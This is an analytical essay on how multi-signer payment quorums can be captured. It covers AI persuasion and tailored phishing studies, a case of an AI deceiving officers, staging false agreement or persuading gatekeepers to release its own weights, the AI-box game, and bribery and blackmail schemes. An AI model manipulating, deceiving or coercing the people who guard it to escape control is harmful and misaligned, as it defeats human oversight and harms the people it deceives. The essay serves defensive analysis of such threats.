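A formal quorum has the same weakness if its members rely on each other's opinions. Under the company's 3-of-5 rule, a fraudster could invite each officer to a separate call in which the other four appear to have approved the payment. Three officers might then sign, each thinking the others had already examined it.

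## Can one AI persuade every signer, each in a different way?

AI systems can already persuade strangers in text conversations better than expert humans can, and they can write a tailored email for a few cents. This does not show that an AI could talk a whole quorum of trained signers into breaking a rule they understand. Deceiving every signer looks more feasible, because tailoring has improved phishing emails more than it has improved arguments.

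### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting one AI to capture a quorum rests on four claims:

1. The AI can identify enough signers and get their attention.
2. It can run all the approaches at once, at little extra cost for each.
3. By fitting each approach to its target, it has a high chance of success with every signer (a high p).
4. Nobody notices any of the approaches in time to stop the action.

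If all four are true, the company's 3-of-5 rule gives little protection, because a quorum like this is weaker than a single signer when p is above one half.

An adversary that can attack many targets could succeed with a much lower p. If each officer has an independent 10% chance of giving way, the AI captures the quorum in only 0.9% of attacks. But if it attacks 100 companies that use the same rule, it has a 58% chance of capturing at least one quorum. A thief may not care which company the money comes from, but an AI that wants one particular thing, such as a copy of its own weights, has to win over the people who guard it.

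### What changes when every approach is different

Human con artists also tailor their stories, but each story takes a person's time. To deceive five officers with different jobs, languages and temperaments, a human team would have to research each one and keep up five separate deceptions. An AI can do this work for all five at once, so the officers' differences no longer multiply the effort. The officers might still be statistically independent, but compromising the third would take less additional effort than compromising the first.

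Approaching everyone also raises the chance of success, even if the AI is no more persuasive than a human. Suppose p, the chance of persuading each officer, is 0.3. A con artist who has time for only three officers must win over all three, which happens 2.7% of the time. An AI that approaches all five can win over any three of them, and succeeds 16% of the time.

Tailored messages are also harder to connect. When one officer reports a suspicious email, a security team can search the other mailboxes for the same sender, link or wording. That search finds nothing if one officer received a supplier's query, another a legal notice and a third a note from a former colleague.

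Finally, the AI can tell each officer that the others agree, much as Arup's fraudsters staged agreement on a video call. This claim is false at first but can become true. Because the AI is talking to all five officers at once, it can press whichever one seems closest to giving way, then point the others to a genuine approval on their screens. Suppose an officer gives way 30% of the time before seeing any approvals, 50% after seeing one real approval and 60% after seeing two. The chance of persuading three particular officers in turn is then 9%, compared with 2.7% if none of them saw the others' approvals.

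### Finding the signers and getting their attention

Finding people is easier than persuading them. Given only the email addresses of a university's staff, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues found public information about 4,010 of 7,741 employees (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). An automated tool tested by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues produced accurate profiles of its targets 88% of the time (*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, 2026). Universities publish staff directories, but a company doesn't need to announce who approves its payments. Still, a thief who has read one officer's email probably knows who the others are.

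Getting those people to listen is harder. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be getting people to engage at all, and their participants were paid to talk to it. An officer can ignore a stranger's message, but an AI that the officers already use as an assistant would not face this obstacle, since they come to it with questions.

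### Running the approaches at once

In the university experiment, Czybik and colleagues generated 4,010 tailored emails for about $120. Each email cost roughly three cents and took roughly 45 seconds, while a senior researcher took seven minutes to write one by hand. The saving is trivial for a five-person quorum, because a human could write all five emails in 35 minutes.

Automation matters much more when the attacker builds a long relationship with the target, as in the six months of preparation behind the Drift theft. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from compounds that run romance-baiting scams, in which scammers befriend people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. They followed scripts and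 playbooks, so an AI could readily take over their work.

Gressel and colleagues then had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. The participants believed both were human. They trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator, a difference of about six people. The experiment covered the trust-building stages of a scam, not the investment fraud that follows. Even so, it suggests that an AI could keep up several friendships at once without employing a person for each. To attend conferences in several countries, as Drift's false trading firm did, the AI would have to hire people.

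### Tests against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about persuasive skill. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. The first version, from June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the November revision limits the claim to text.

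In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with the changes after a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

The study recruited strong human opponents. Some were ordinary people who finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

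| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The AI's lead over humans was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 listener groups the researchers examined, so it did not depend on one susceptible kind of person.

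For the second experiment, debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. (The table's last row uses the AI's results from this experiment alone. Measured in the same way, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

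The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and a 92-second wait, close to what the debaters managed, the gap between it and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the human and AI conditions, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Listeners' suspicion that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with how many of that partner's claims were false.

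The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, not from insight into each person that human experts lack. If an officer can only receive short messages at a human pace, the AI may be no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, but it could still hold five such conversations at once.

The advantage also depends on the model and the kind of contest. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, took part in 100 formal debates with 20 experienced debaters. Outside raters judged it the winner in 51.2% of them. They tended to rate it clearer and more confident than the humans, but about equally convincing.

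#### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment measured donations. People talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead was 10.8 pence in the first version of the paper, from June, and 14.7 pence in the revision. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, quotes the June figures, including the claim that the AI was "nearly 3x" as effective.

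An officer either approves a payment or doesn't, so for a quorum the share of people who gave anything matters more than the average gift. That share was only 6.0 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers. Much of the AI's success came from larger gifts from people who donated.

### Does tailoring make an argument more persuasive?

In the largest test, tailoring arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with 76,977 British adults. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. The researchers also trained models on personal data such as age, gender and party. On average, these methods moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points, and none added more than one point in any experiment.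 Asking a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of just to be as persuasive as possible, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Smaller studies disagree on whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that tailored appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than both. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing a person's agreement when it had personal data. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes GPT-4's success with such data as a win over human debaters, and a comparison with humans can't separate the value of the data from the model's general skill. Research on personalization was also thin until recently, as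 *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly used it.

Tailoring could help a real adversary more than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. First, they measure the effect of giving a model a file of personal data, but a model without a file can still adapt to a person by answering each objection as it comes up. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Second, the files held little information. A thief might have an officer's old emails or know about their debts or quarrels with the finance director, and none of the files contained these.

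On political questions, at least, a model that gives everyone many facts persuades people nearly as well as one that tailors its arguments to each listener. These results still count against the common idea that AI manipulates people by finding the one argument each of them can't resist.

### Tailored phishing

Tailoring has a clearer effect in phishing, where a message has to look genuine but doesn't have to win an argument. Czybik and colleagues emailed a university's staff during a training exercise, a week after the university had warned everyone that test messages were coming. Heiding and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 101 people in four groups.

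The last column shows what these rates could mean for the company's officers, assuming that each click counts as an approval and that the officers are independent.

| Study | Email | Recipients who clicked | Chance of capturing a 3-of-5 quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by AI | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, by hand | 4.1% | 0.06% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by AI | 10.0% | 0.9% |
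| Czybik and colleagues | Tailored by hand | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Control | 12% | 1.4% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Tailored by AI | 54% | 57% |
| Heiding and colleagues | By human experts | 54% | 57% |

The last column shows that a quorum magnifies differences in skill. Going from generic to AI-tailored email raised clicks less than threefold, but it raised the chance of at least three successes out of five by at least about 13-fold. The column is not a forecast, because a click is much easier to obtain than an approval.

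The comparison at the university exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, while all the tailored ones went to staff with some. Among staff with public information, the published subgroup click rates average about 7% for generic emails written by AI and 5% for generic emails written by hand. Tailoring by AI therefore raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, rather than almost 3.

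In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the AI did much worse than a researcher who wrote emails by hand from the same public information, although only 99 of the handwritten emails arrived. The team used freely available models on their own hardware and describe their result as a conservative lower bound. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the AI matched the human experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so a few more or fewer clicks would have changed the result noticeably.

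More information did not always help. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the AI-tailored emails, half the rate of staff with shorter profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and drifted from their subject, which may have made the emails less convincing. Well-known people may also be more careful, though staff with the longest profiles clicked only slightly less than others on generic emails.

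*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) looked at why details sometimes backfire. The researchers showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests through an unusual channel. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the study measured what people find convincing, not how often they would click at work.

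The company's officers expect payment requests to follow a routine. An AI that has information about the routine can imitate it, while one that has only an officer's hobbies and job title may make a request that draws attention.

### Why a changed opinion is weak evidence about a signer

The persuasion experiments don't give a value of p for a trained officer. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. The closest measure to a capture rate is the share of opponents who switched sides. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

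If officers were as easy to persuade as the participants, the AI would capture a 3-of-5 quorum 46% of the time, and the humans 9% to 22% of the time. But an officer who approves a forbidden payment could lose their job or go to prison, while a participant loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy. Officers also refuse requests as part of their job, and they can stop the conversation, call a colleague or wait until tomorrow.

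Actions are better evidence than opinions. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. Factual argument, the best method for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight for getting people to sign.

The increase in signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An officer who believes in the rule is like an opponent of the petition, so the AI may have little success with them. But some officers may already resent the approval process or think it's too slow. An adversary that can talk to all five officers has a better chance of finding the ones who do, and might only need to give them an excuse.

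Real attempts at persuasion can also fail. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents being tested had pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

The experiments may also understate the danger. Each conversation was short, and the AI could not impersonate a colleague, forge a document or come back the next day with a better story. The AI's effect on opinions did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But this fading offers little protection, because the adversary needs the officer to agree only long enough to approve the payment.

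### Would anyone raise the alarm?

By approaching every officer, the AI gives every officer a chance to report it. Suppose that any report stops the payment, and that officers who don't give way either raise the alarm in time or quietly ignore the request:

| Share of unconvinced officers who raise the alarm | Success if p = 0.3 | Success if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 99% |
| A quarter | 9.8% | 88% |
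| Half | 5.0% | 77% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 68% |
| All | 0.2% | 59% |
| Any share, if the AI approaches only three officers | 2.7% | 73% |

When p is 0.3, the AI does better by approaching only three officers than all five if more than about two thirds of unconvinced officers report the attempt. When p is 0.9, even perfect reporting stops only about four attacks in ten, because the AI usually persuades all five officers and nobody is left to report it.

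Tailoring a message to its target probably makes the target less likely to report it. In Francia and colleagues' survey, people who said they would not open the link were less likely to report the more personal emails and more likely to delete them, though many still chose to investigate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that were better personalized.

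Automatic filters may not help much with long conversations. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular safety filters on romance-baiting dialogues, and the filters detected none of them. Each message looked like ordinary friendly conversation, and the harm lay in where the conversation was leading. An officer could have the same difficulty. The officer has no reason to report someone posing as a colleague who asks about holidays in March, and may no longer think of that person as a stranger when they request a payment in June.

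An AI that moves quickly can finish persuading the officers before they compare notes, but an urgent request that reaches all five in the same hour may also prompt them to call each other. A slow campaign looks more natural but gives each officer more chances to mention the request to the others.

### How far can one extrapolate?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six abilities in which a machine might far exceed people, and gives the example of an AI that persuades its gatekeepers to release it. There is no obvious reason why the best human persuaders should be the limit, and in the 2026 experiments AI already outperformed them in one medium.

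Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to make the same point by experiment. In 2002 he played an AI confined to a sealed computer, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by refusing, and Yudkowsky could not offer real payment. The first two volunteers both let him out. He later said he had played three more sessions for stakes of thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two.

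The players agreed to reveal only the outcomes, so nobody else can examine how he won. He may have used arguments that would work on a real guard, or ones that work only in a game where releasing the AI harms no one. Three wins in five sessions are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The sessions show that people who are confident they will refuse sometimes don't, and that the persuader doesn't have to be superhuman. They are weaker evidence about signers, since a company's officers have real money to protect and aren't obliged to keep talking for two hours.

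Measured trends modestly support extrapolation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their 2025 experiments that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinions 1.6 points further, and one trained with a hundred times as much would move them 3.2 points further. Differences in later training mattered more, with two versions of the same OpenAI model differing by 3.5 points. Gains of this size would make AI steadily more persuasive, but they don't by themselves lead to a machine that nobody can resist. The estimates concern short political conversations, so they might miss improvements in a system that could plan a months-long deception.

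Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect firmer limits. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their view of AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. In an essay discussed on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls their general view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong. The prediction about persuasion is narrower, and it can be compared with the 2026 results directly:

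| Result | Did AI compete with trained humans? | Did people act? | Was it against their interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policy | Yes, and AI won | No | No |
| Donations to Save the Children | Yes, and AI won | Yes | Slightly, at a cost of up to £1 |
| Petitions | No | Yes | No |
| Phishing at the university | Yes, and the human won | Yes | Yes, but they didn't know it |

The opinion experiments refute the claim that trained humans can match AI at every kind of persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction. The donation experiment comes closest to testing it, and the result counts somewhat against them. But many people are glad to have given a few pence to a children's charity, and the canvassers worked alone. The debaters could not use their coaching tool during the conversations that counted, so it doesn't test the part of the prediction about automated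 tools either.

The phishing results seem to fit the prediction better, since a skilled human beat the AI at one university and tied with it in the smaller experiment. But those recipients were deceived about what they were doing, and it isn't clear that the prediction was meant to cover deception. The romance-baiting experiment is evidence against the prediction, although 22 people are too few to settle the matter. A direct test would compare how well an AI and a team of professionals can persuade trained signers to approve something the signers know is forbidden, with stakes high enough that refusing is clearly in the signers' interest.

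The company could lose its money even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. An officer who mistakes a false invoice for a real one thinks approving it is part of the job, so the AI does not have to persuade the officer to act against anyone's interest.

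## Does a larger quorum cost more to bribe?

A larger quorum does not necessarily cost more to bribe. In theory, an outsider can buy a majority for almost nothing, even if every voter understands the proposal and would be worse off if it passed. This kind of bribery works much less well on signers who would each lose their job for signing.

Bribery therefore also tests the assumption of additive effort. In the thefts described earlier, each further signer took little extra effort to compromise because the signers used the same display, worked for the same employer or trusted the same false friend. With bribes, each further signer can also add little to the attackers' cost, even when the signers share nothing and make no mistakes.

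### Three neighbours and a developer

In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) asks whether corrupting a group takes more money than corrupting one person. In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green area, and a developer wants to buy it for very little and cover it with houses. The sale would cost each neighbour the equivalent of $10,000. It needs two of the three votes, and all three neighbours intend to vote no.

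If one neighbour decided alone, the developer would have to pay that person slightly more than $10,000. Instead, she offers each of the three a penny for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive if the sale would have failed without it, which happens when exactly one of the other two also votes yes.

Each neighbour can then work out the result of either vote:

| What the other two do | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
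|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | $0 | Gains $0.01 |
| One votes yes | $0 | Loses $10,000, receives $10,000.01 |
| Both vote yes | Loses $10,000 | Loses $10,000, receives $0.01 |

Voting yes is a penny better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so no vote is decisive and the developer pays three cents in total. She never pays the $10,000, but promising it removes the only case in which a neighbour would have done better by voting no.

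Talking to each other does not help the neighbours, because each gains a penny by breaking a promise to vote no, whatever the others do. The developer can also make her offers privately, because no neighbour needs to know what the others were offered. If a penny seems too little to sway anybody, she could offer each neighbour $100, which is still only 1% of what each loses. The sale goes through even if she gains far less from it than the $30,000 the neighbours lose between them.

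### What the trick requires

The developer must be able to see how everyone voted, since her payments depend on the whole vote. Dal Bó (2007), the published article also called *Bribing Voters*, describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. The neighbours must also believe that she would pay. For that, she probably needs at least $20,000 available, because if only two neighbours voted yes, both votes would be decisive. The neighbours must care about the sale and the money but not about their own part in the sale, and they must be unable to make binding agreements with each other.

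The result holds for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. The briber needs at least one more yes vote than the threshold, so that no single vote is decisive. Under the company's 3-of-5 rule, she could make the offer to only four of the five officers. If all five had to agree, every yes vote would be decisive, and she would have to compensate all five officers in full.

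A real quorum may also differ from a committee vote in timing. If the bank releases a payment as soon as the third approval arrives, the fourth officer never signs, and all three approvals are decisive. The briber then has to pay three bribes in full. To avoid this, she would have to collect a fourth approval before submitting any of them, which is easier on systems that let signers approve now and execute later, as Drift's did.

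### Approaching people one at a time

A briber who approaches people one at a time can get nearly the same result with simpler offers. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) studies a leader who visits committee members in turn and promises each a payment if a vote takes place.

Suppose the developer would gain $30,000 from the sale. If the first neighbour refuses, she can still afford to pay the other two $10,000 each, so refusing would only delay the sale. The first neighbour therefore accepts a payment close to zero. The second does the same, because the developer could pay the third instead.

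If she would gain only $15,000, these promises fail, because she could not afford two full payments. But she could pay the first neighbour $10,000 up front. That money is gone whatever happens next, so she would still be willing to spend up to $15,000 on one more vote. The second neighbour knows that she could afford to pay the third instead, and again accepts almost nothing, so two votes cost her about as much as one.

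In the main version of this model, everyone can see which members the leader has approached and what they agreed to. The members must also be patient, because a member who valued delay for its own sake would demand more.

These results could help explain the Tullock paradox, which is that interest groups seem to receive political favours worth far more than they spend on influence. Dal Bó cites American data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending is around 10,000. This is weak evidence for his model, because the benefits may have other causes and the recorded spending may leave out other forms of influence.

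### Bribing more people than necessary

Dal Bó also considered a developer who can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote. He concluded that she would have to compensate two neighbours in full, at a cost of about $20,000. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows that she can pay much less if the neighbours are unsure how strongly the others object.

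In their example, three members vote at the same time and a proposal needs two votes. Each member privately knows how much they would lose, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning. If she bribes only two members, each knows that their vote could be decisive, so she has to offer each of them the largest possible loss, 1, for a total of 2.

Suppose instead that she openly offers all three the same bribe, b. A member votes yes if b is larger than the member's loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. Members with small losses accept most readily, so there will be some cutoff, v, below which members vote yes and above which they vote no. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v). For a member right at the cutoff, the expected cost of voting yes is therefore

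v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v).

This cost is highest at v = 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. If the bribe is any larger, a member at the cutoff would always rather accept, so no cutoff can last and everyone votes yes. Three bribes of 8/27 cost 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two members. Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that whenever several stable outcomes are possible, members settle on the one that is worst for the buyer, so the result does not depend on members coordinating badly.

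With a threshold of m, the cheapest plan bribes at least 3m/2 − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. For a threshold of 20, that means at least 29 bribes, or roughly 50% more than the buyer needs. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she bribes everyone. Their formulas for that case give these total costs, where 1 is the price of being certain to win over a single signer:

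| Quorum | All vote at once | Members vote in turn | Paying only m signers, in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 3-of-9 | 0.82 | 1.29 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 1.64 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 30-of-50 | 3.44 | 2.38 | 30 |

When everyone votes at once, a 2-of-3 quorum costs less to bribe than one person, and a 3-of-5 quorum costs only 4% more than one person. Adding four signers without raising the threshold makes the quorum cheaper to bribe. Going from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10 raises the cost by only 45%. Raising the threshold among the same five signers increases the cost more, and if all five must agree, the briber has to pay each of them the full price.

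Voting in turn makes small quorums more expensive to bribe but large ones cheaper. Early voters in a large committee accept bribes and rely on the many later voters to reject the proposal.

#### Diversity and transparency

An earlier working paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), recommends choosing committee members with different backgrounds, because the buyer then knows less about how much each would lose. But diversity reliably raises the cost of bribery only when the threshold is also high. It makes it more likely that some member objects strongly, which is expensive for the buyer, but it also makes it harder for members to predict each other's votes, which helps the buyer. Under unanimity, only the first effect remains. If five members' losses lie between 0.4 and 0.6, buying them all costs 3. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, it costs 5, although the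 average loss is the same.

They also find that a committee is more expensive to bribe when it publishes less about the vote. For a committee of seven with a threshold of four, the buyer pays 4 if she learns only whether the proposal passed. They found a scheme that costs her 3.86 if the committee publishes the number of yes votes. If she can see each member's vote, the formula used in the table gives a cost of 1.18.

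#### Secret offers

The savings disappear if the buyer makes simple offers in private. She may claim to have bribed all five officers, but they have no reason to believe her, since bribing only three would be cheaper. Each officer then assumes that their own signature is decisive and demands full compensation. Anyone bribing a company's officers will usually want secrecy, so this limit is substantial. Dal Bó's decisive-vote offers avoid it because they work whatever each officer believes about the others.

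Some bribers do accept publicity. Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe how Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader, tampered with a jury in 1962. According to a former associate who testified against him, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered rather little and carried on after one juror reported him. This resembles the buyer's best strategy in their model, but only loosely, because a federal conviction requires a unanimous jury and one bribed juror could have been enough to prevent it.

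### Signers who answer for their own signatures

So far we have assumed that voters care only about the result. But an officer who signs a fraudulent payment may also lose their job, go to prison or feel guilty, even if the payment would have gone through without their signature. The briber has to compensate every officer whose signature she buys for these consequences.

Dal Bó adds such a cost to his model. The developer can then choose between two methods. She can make decisive-vote offers to all three neighbours and pay each of them the personal cost, or she can pay two neighbours for both the personal cost and the $10,000 loss. The cheaper method gives these prices:

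| Personal cost of voting yes | Price of one person deciding alone | Price of a 2-of-3 majority |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | Almost nothing |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $3,000 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $110,000 | $220,000 |

Once the personal cost is at least twice the loss from the sale, two votes cost exactly twice as much as one, so the assumption that effort is additive holds again. Simple bribes behave similarly. Under the company's 3-of-5 rule, if the personal cost is large enough, the cheapest option is to bribe only three officers and pay each the full price.

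The company's officers are probably near the bottom of this table. An officer who owns no shares may lose little when the company loses a million dollars, but could lose a career if investigators find their signature on the payment. A larger quorum of accountable signers should therefore cost more to corrupt through ordinary bribery. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) suggests that discouraging capture may be one reason committees exist. In its model, the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake.

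But a briber may be able to lower the personal risk for every officer at once. A forged instruction from the chief executive, for example, would give all five the same excuse. Officers may also feel safer signing if they expect to share the blame with several colleagues. Accountability, like software, can therefore fail for several signers from a single cause.

### Agreements among signers and rival bribers

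Signers could protect themselves by making binding agreements before any briber arrives. If each neighbour who voted yes had to pay a large sum to those who voted no, a penny bribe would no longer be enough. Dal Bó points out that such agreements require members to have enough money and someone to enforce the terms. He suggests that political parties partly fill this role for legislators. A company's officers are unlikely to sign contracts with each other, but their employment contracts can serve a similar purpose by penalizing each officer for a corrupt signature.

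A committee can also give itself the power to switch to unanimity after it hears the offers. The neighbours would have good reason to switch, since each of them could then block the sale. This makes almost free capture impossible, but how much protection it gives depends on how easily members can make the switch. If all three must agree to it, the developer can pay one neighbour $10,000 to prevent it. If any one neighbour can demand unanimity, the developer has to compensate all three. Dal Bó recognizes that this second version in effect gives every member a veto, which would make most real committees unworkable.

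A rival briber who wants the opposite result can also raise the price. In Dal Bó's model, competition between two outsiders prevents either from capturing the vote almost for free, but such capture can survive if a rival would have to pay even a small cost to compete. In a theft, normally only the thief offers bribes. The company could compete by rewarding officers who report a bribe, but it would have to promise the reward in advance because it does not know when a briber will approach them.

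### Should signatures be secret?

Secret ballots protect elections because a voter can't prove to a buyer how they voted. The buyer can pay only according to the result, so she must make a full payment for every vote she needs. Secrecy also removes personal accountability, which is a loss in a legislature, where members answer to their constituents, but not in an election, where ordinary voters answer to nobody for their vote. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from accountability is strong and well informed.

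A payment quorum usually meets that condition, and keeping its signatures secret would be difficult anyway. Approval systems normally record who signed, and an officer can show that record to a briber as proof. Even if a threshold signature conceals who took part, a willing officer could still give the briber their part of the signature or film the screen while signing. Hiding the signers' identities would therefore hinder the company's auditors more than it would hinder a briber.

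Hiding the officers' identities before they sign makes more sense, since a briber can't make offers to people it hasn't identified. The names can stay confidential while the auditors keep a full record of who approved what.

### Why threats are different

Louis-Sidois and Musolff note that their buyer could threaten to punish members who vote no instead of rewarding those who vote yes. Unlike a bribe, a threat costs her something only if it fails. If she has the means to carry out the threats and the members believe her, everyone gives in and she pays nothing. The costs in their model then measure the resources she must have, not what she spends.

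Much of the reasoning about bribes also applies to threats. An officer who expects the others to sign has less reason to refuse, so a smaller threat may be enough. The person making the threat must be able to tell who refused, and attributable signatures make that easier. Accountability still helps, because the threat has to be worse than what the officer would suffer for signing.

Unanimity protects much less well against threats than against bribes. Suppose a blackmailer can harm only one of the five officers. The blackmailer sends them all the same numbered list of their names and threatens to harm the first person on it who refuses to sign. The first officer is certain to be harmed for refusing, and so signs. The second officer can foresee this and is therefore in the same position, as is each officer further down the list. If each officer would rather sign than be harmed, and all of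 them believe the blackmailer, one threat is enough to make all five sign, whereas a briber would have to pay every one of them.

A blackmailer runs a greater risk of being reported than a briber does. An officer who has taken a bribe has committed a crime and has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a threatened officer has done nothing wrong, and any of the five could go to the police before signing. Threatening a whole quorum is therefore dangerous for the blackmailer if the officers trust the company to protect them, but much less so if the threat is to publish something they are desperate to hide.

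## Can the choice of signers and threshold make a quorum harder to capture?

A company can make its quorum much harder to capture by choosing signers who have little in common, raising the threshold, replacing old key shares or concealing who the signers are. These measures work best against theft, shared software and corrupt employers. Most of them force an adversary to make more separate attacks, so they help less against an AI that can tailor many attacks with little effort.

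### Signers with less in common

If all five of the company's officers use the same model of phone, an attacker who finds one flaw in that model can capture them all. Diversity means spreading the officers across different phones, software, employers and countries, so that no single weakness exposes enough of them to form a quorum. For machines that hold key shares, Brandão and colleagues list the operating system, vendor, processor design, location and access controls among the features that can differ.

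The way officers are spread across the phones matters more than the number of models. Suppose that each model independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets the adversary take over every phone of that kind:

| Phone models | Officers using each model | Chance of capturing a 3-of-5 quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.73% |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.73% |
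| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12% |

Adding a second model doesn't reduce the risk, because three officers still share the first. With three models, no single flaw affects three officers, and the risk falls to about a seventh. A fourth model doesn't reduce it further under this rule.

Besides being more work to maintain, five phone models make it more likely that the adversary can take over at least one officer's phone. The chance is 5% with one model and 23% with five. The increase hardly matters if a single phone is useless to the adversary, but it matters a lot if one phone reveals confidential payments or can block every decision.

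Choosing officers from different employers and countries helps in the same way. A dishonest manager can pressure people in one firm, and a government can coerce people in one country. These differences are less useful against tailored manipulation, because an AI can write to each officer in the right language and about the right job. But if the officers use separate email systems, assistants and payment displays, the AI has to deceive each of them directly instead of altering one screen, as Bybit's attackers did.

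### Listing the groups that could fall together

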